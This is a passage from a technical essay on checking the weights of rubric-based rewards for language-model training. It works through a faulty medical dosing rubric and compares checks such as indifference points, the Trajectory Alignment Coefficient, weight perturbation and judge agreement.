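The solution is p = 1/6, so this reward function favours driving whenever fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash, even though its designer may have thought -50 was a severe penalty.

The dosing rubric with H as intended has an equally surprising indifference point. Compare a correct but plain answer that never invents anything, worth 9 points, with a complete and well-presented one that includes an invented claim with probability p. Their expected totals are equal when:

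15 - 10p = 9

Here p is 0.6, so the rubric allows up to a 60% chance of an invented claim in exchange for headings, plain language and brevity. If the policy team will accept at most 10%, the penalty needs to be 60 points, or the style criteria need to be worth far less. Cutting each style criterion to 1 point lowers the allowed risk only to 30%.

The calculation also exposes a reversed sign. If H has the wrong sign, the equation becomes 5 + 10p = -1, which gives p = -0.6. No valid probability makes the two answers score equally, because a higher risk of invention now raises the expected score.

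### Measuring agreement with a ranking

An author with several ranked responses may want one figure for how well the weights reproduce the ranking. Muslimani and colleagues, who include Knox, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* for this purpose. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of an agent, and in the rubric setting it corresponds to a single response. The coefficient applies a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, to the pairs that a person has compared:

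coefficient = (P - Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function orders as the person did, and Q is the number it orders the other way. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result ranges from -1 for a complete reversal to +1 for full agreement.

Suppose the dosing author compares the four original rollouts with one another, which gives six pairs. The author also ranks the well-presented answer with the children's dose below both the complete answer and the correct but plain one, bringing the total to eight pairs. How that answer ranks against the two weakest rollouts is less obvious, so the author omits those pairs, as the method allows.

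| Version of the rubric | Pairs in the right order | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| H reversed, style criteria at 2 points | 4 of 8 | 0.00 |
| H reversed, style criteria at 1 point | 5 of 8 | 0.25 |
| H as intended, style criteria at 2 points | 7 of 8 | 0.75 |
| H as intended, style criteria at 1 point | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |

The coefficient improves as the author fixes each fault, and the pairs in the wrong order show where the fault is. The coefficient alone can mislead, because 0.75 seems high even though the only wrong pair is the one that would harm a patient. As with fitted weights, matching the ranking perfectly doesn't prove that the weights are right.

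Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each response's total doesn't change the coefficient. This suits GRPO, which removes the effects of both. But the coefficient also doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between responses' totals, which can still affect the advantages in a group.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose reward functions for a simple simulated task called Hungry-Thirsty. When they had the coefficient, their success rate at choosing reward functions that trained well rose by 41%, and their perceived mental workload fell by a factor of 1.5. About 82% of them preferred having it. The differences were statistically significant, but the study covered only one small task.

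A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), had participants tune reward functions themselves. When participants could see the coefficient, their reward functions produced agents with higher success rates, and their perceived workload was 30% lower. Participants still went through about 40 iterations of their designs.

For a rubric, most of those iterations would take little compute. If the judge isn't shown the weights, its verdicts don't depend on them, so the author can store the verdicts and recalculate the coefficient after each change in weights. Only a change in the wording of the criteria requires new verdicts. Someone who tries 40 sets of weights on the same eight comparisons will probably overfit to them, so it would be wise to keep a few comparisons back for a final test.

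### Reading the exchange rates back in words

The author can also translate the weights into sentences and ask the policy team whether it agrees. The faulty dosing rubric produces sentences like these:

- An answer that states no unsupported fact loses twice as many points as it would gain by giving the correct dose.
- An answer with the wrong dose can make up the loss with headings, plain language and brevity.
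- Naming the contraindication is worth as much as using headings and plain language.

Most people would reject the first sentence at once, without needing to know the scoring formula. The second shows the style problem. The third may or may not be acceptable, but the team can discuss it more easily than a bare list of numbers.

Sentences that compare two criteria, such as "The dose is worth two and a half times as much as headings", can sound fine but don't show when several criteria together outweigh an important one. A program can list the smallest groups of criteria that outweigh each important one. For the dose, these are the contraindication plus any one style criterion, and the three style criteria together.

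This check relies on the reader's attention, so it suits one rubric or a shared template better than thousands of separate rubrics. It also can't reveal a missing criterion, because the sentence covers only the existing weights.

### Varying the weights

A rubric's author can find out which rankings depend on the exact weights by changing the weights and scoring the same verdicts again. Suppose the author draws each weight in the dosing rubric at random, independently of the others, from between half and one and a half times its current value. The correct but plain answer then beats the well-presented answer without medical facts in about 92% of draws, but beats the well-presented answer with the children's dose in only about 31%.

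The first ranking is fairly safe, but the second depends on small choices, since raising the dose from 5 points to 6 would produce a tie. The author should deliberately decide how that pair ranks instead of accepting whatever order the weights produce.

A ranking can be stable and still be wrong. If the sign of H's weight is reversed, the ideal answer loses in every draw to the same answer with an invented claim added. The two answers differ only on H, and changing the size of H's weight doesn't change its sign. An author who checked only for instability would judge this the most reliable part of the rubric.

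### Why agreement between judges doesn't validate weights

Many papers report how often a judge agrees with experts or with other judges. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade responses to 101 tasks. The model they chose as judge, o4-mini, had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.603 with the experts, slightly above the 0.589 between the two experts. This is good evidence that the judge's verdicts are about as dependable as an expert's.

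But the calculation uses only the verdicts, so both figures would stay the same if someone reversed every sign in PRBench after the grading. With a reversed H, even perfect judges would give the invented claim its ten-point advantage every time.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three strong models rescore the responses with the same criteria and weights as the training judge, so the comparison could detect wrong verdicts but not wrong weights. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, which exposed a serious problem with the verdicts. With GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the rewards from the training judge and the panel rose together.

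Judges who didn't see the rubric nevertheless preferred the untrained model. Training had improved completeness but reduced factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The panel couldn't detect the decline by rescoring the rubric, because any flaw in the criteria or weights affected both rewards equally.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to failures that the rubrics didn't mention, and describe their evidence as correlational. The rubrics had no negative weights, so the result is mainly a warning about missing penalties. But the panel would also miss an error in the proportions, for the same reason. Judges without a rubric offer a more independent check, but they have their own biases, for example about length, so people should confirm a sample of their preferences.

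Rao and Callison-Burch describe rubric quality assessment as an open problem and write that "consistency cannot establish construct validity", meaning that a score can be repeatable without measuring what its author intended. The consistency ratio for pairwise comparisons has the same limitation, since a model can rank headings above the dose without contradicting itself.

### What the checks cost

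Judging test responses is cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on judging during a training run of 50 steps, each with 32 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt. That is 12,800 responses at roughly a tenth of a cent each, with the judge called once for each of about seven criteria per response. At that price, judging six test responses for each of 40,000 prompts would cost about $225. Longer responses or a stronger judge would raise the cost, and having a model write the test responses would add to it.

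Expert time is the larger expense. If an expert spent one minute on each of PRBench's 19,356 criteria, a full review would take over 320 hours. Asking about the weight during the same reading would add less time than a separate review, because the expert would already have the task in mind.

The table shows what each check finds in the dosing rubric with both faults, and the work involved.

| Check | Reversed H | Style outweighs the dose | Work |
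|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert reads the criteria | Missed | Missed | One reading |
| Ideal answer should score 1 | Found | Missed | 6 verdicts |
| Ideal answer against an empty one | Missed | Missed | 12 verdicts |
| Ideal answer against the same answer with an invented claim | Found | Missed | 12 verdicts |
| Correct but plain answer against a well-presented one with the children's dose | Missed | Found | 12 verdicts |
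| Indifference point between style and invention | Found | Only indirectly | Arithmetic |
| Coefficient from eight comparisons | Found | Found | 30 verdicts and the author's ranking |
| Exchange rates in words | Found | Found, if the sentences cover combinations | Arithmetic and a careful reader |
| Varying the weights | Missed | Flagged as unstable | Arithmetic on stored verdicts |

For a large set of automatically written rubrics, the ideal-answer check is the best place to start, because a program can run it wherever a reference answer exists and send only the failures to a person. Trade-off pairs are harder to automate, since someone has to decide which answer should score higher. A developer could write pairs for a few dozen prompts in each domain and use the results to correct the points assigned to each label. For the dosing rubric, testing an ideal answer and one trade-off pair would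 take 18 verdicts and reveal both faults.
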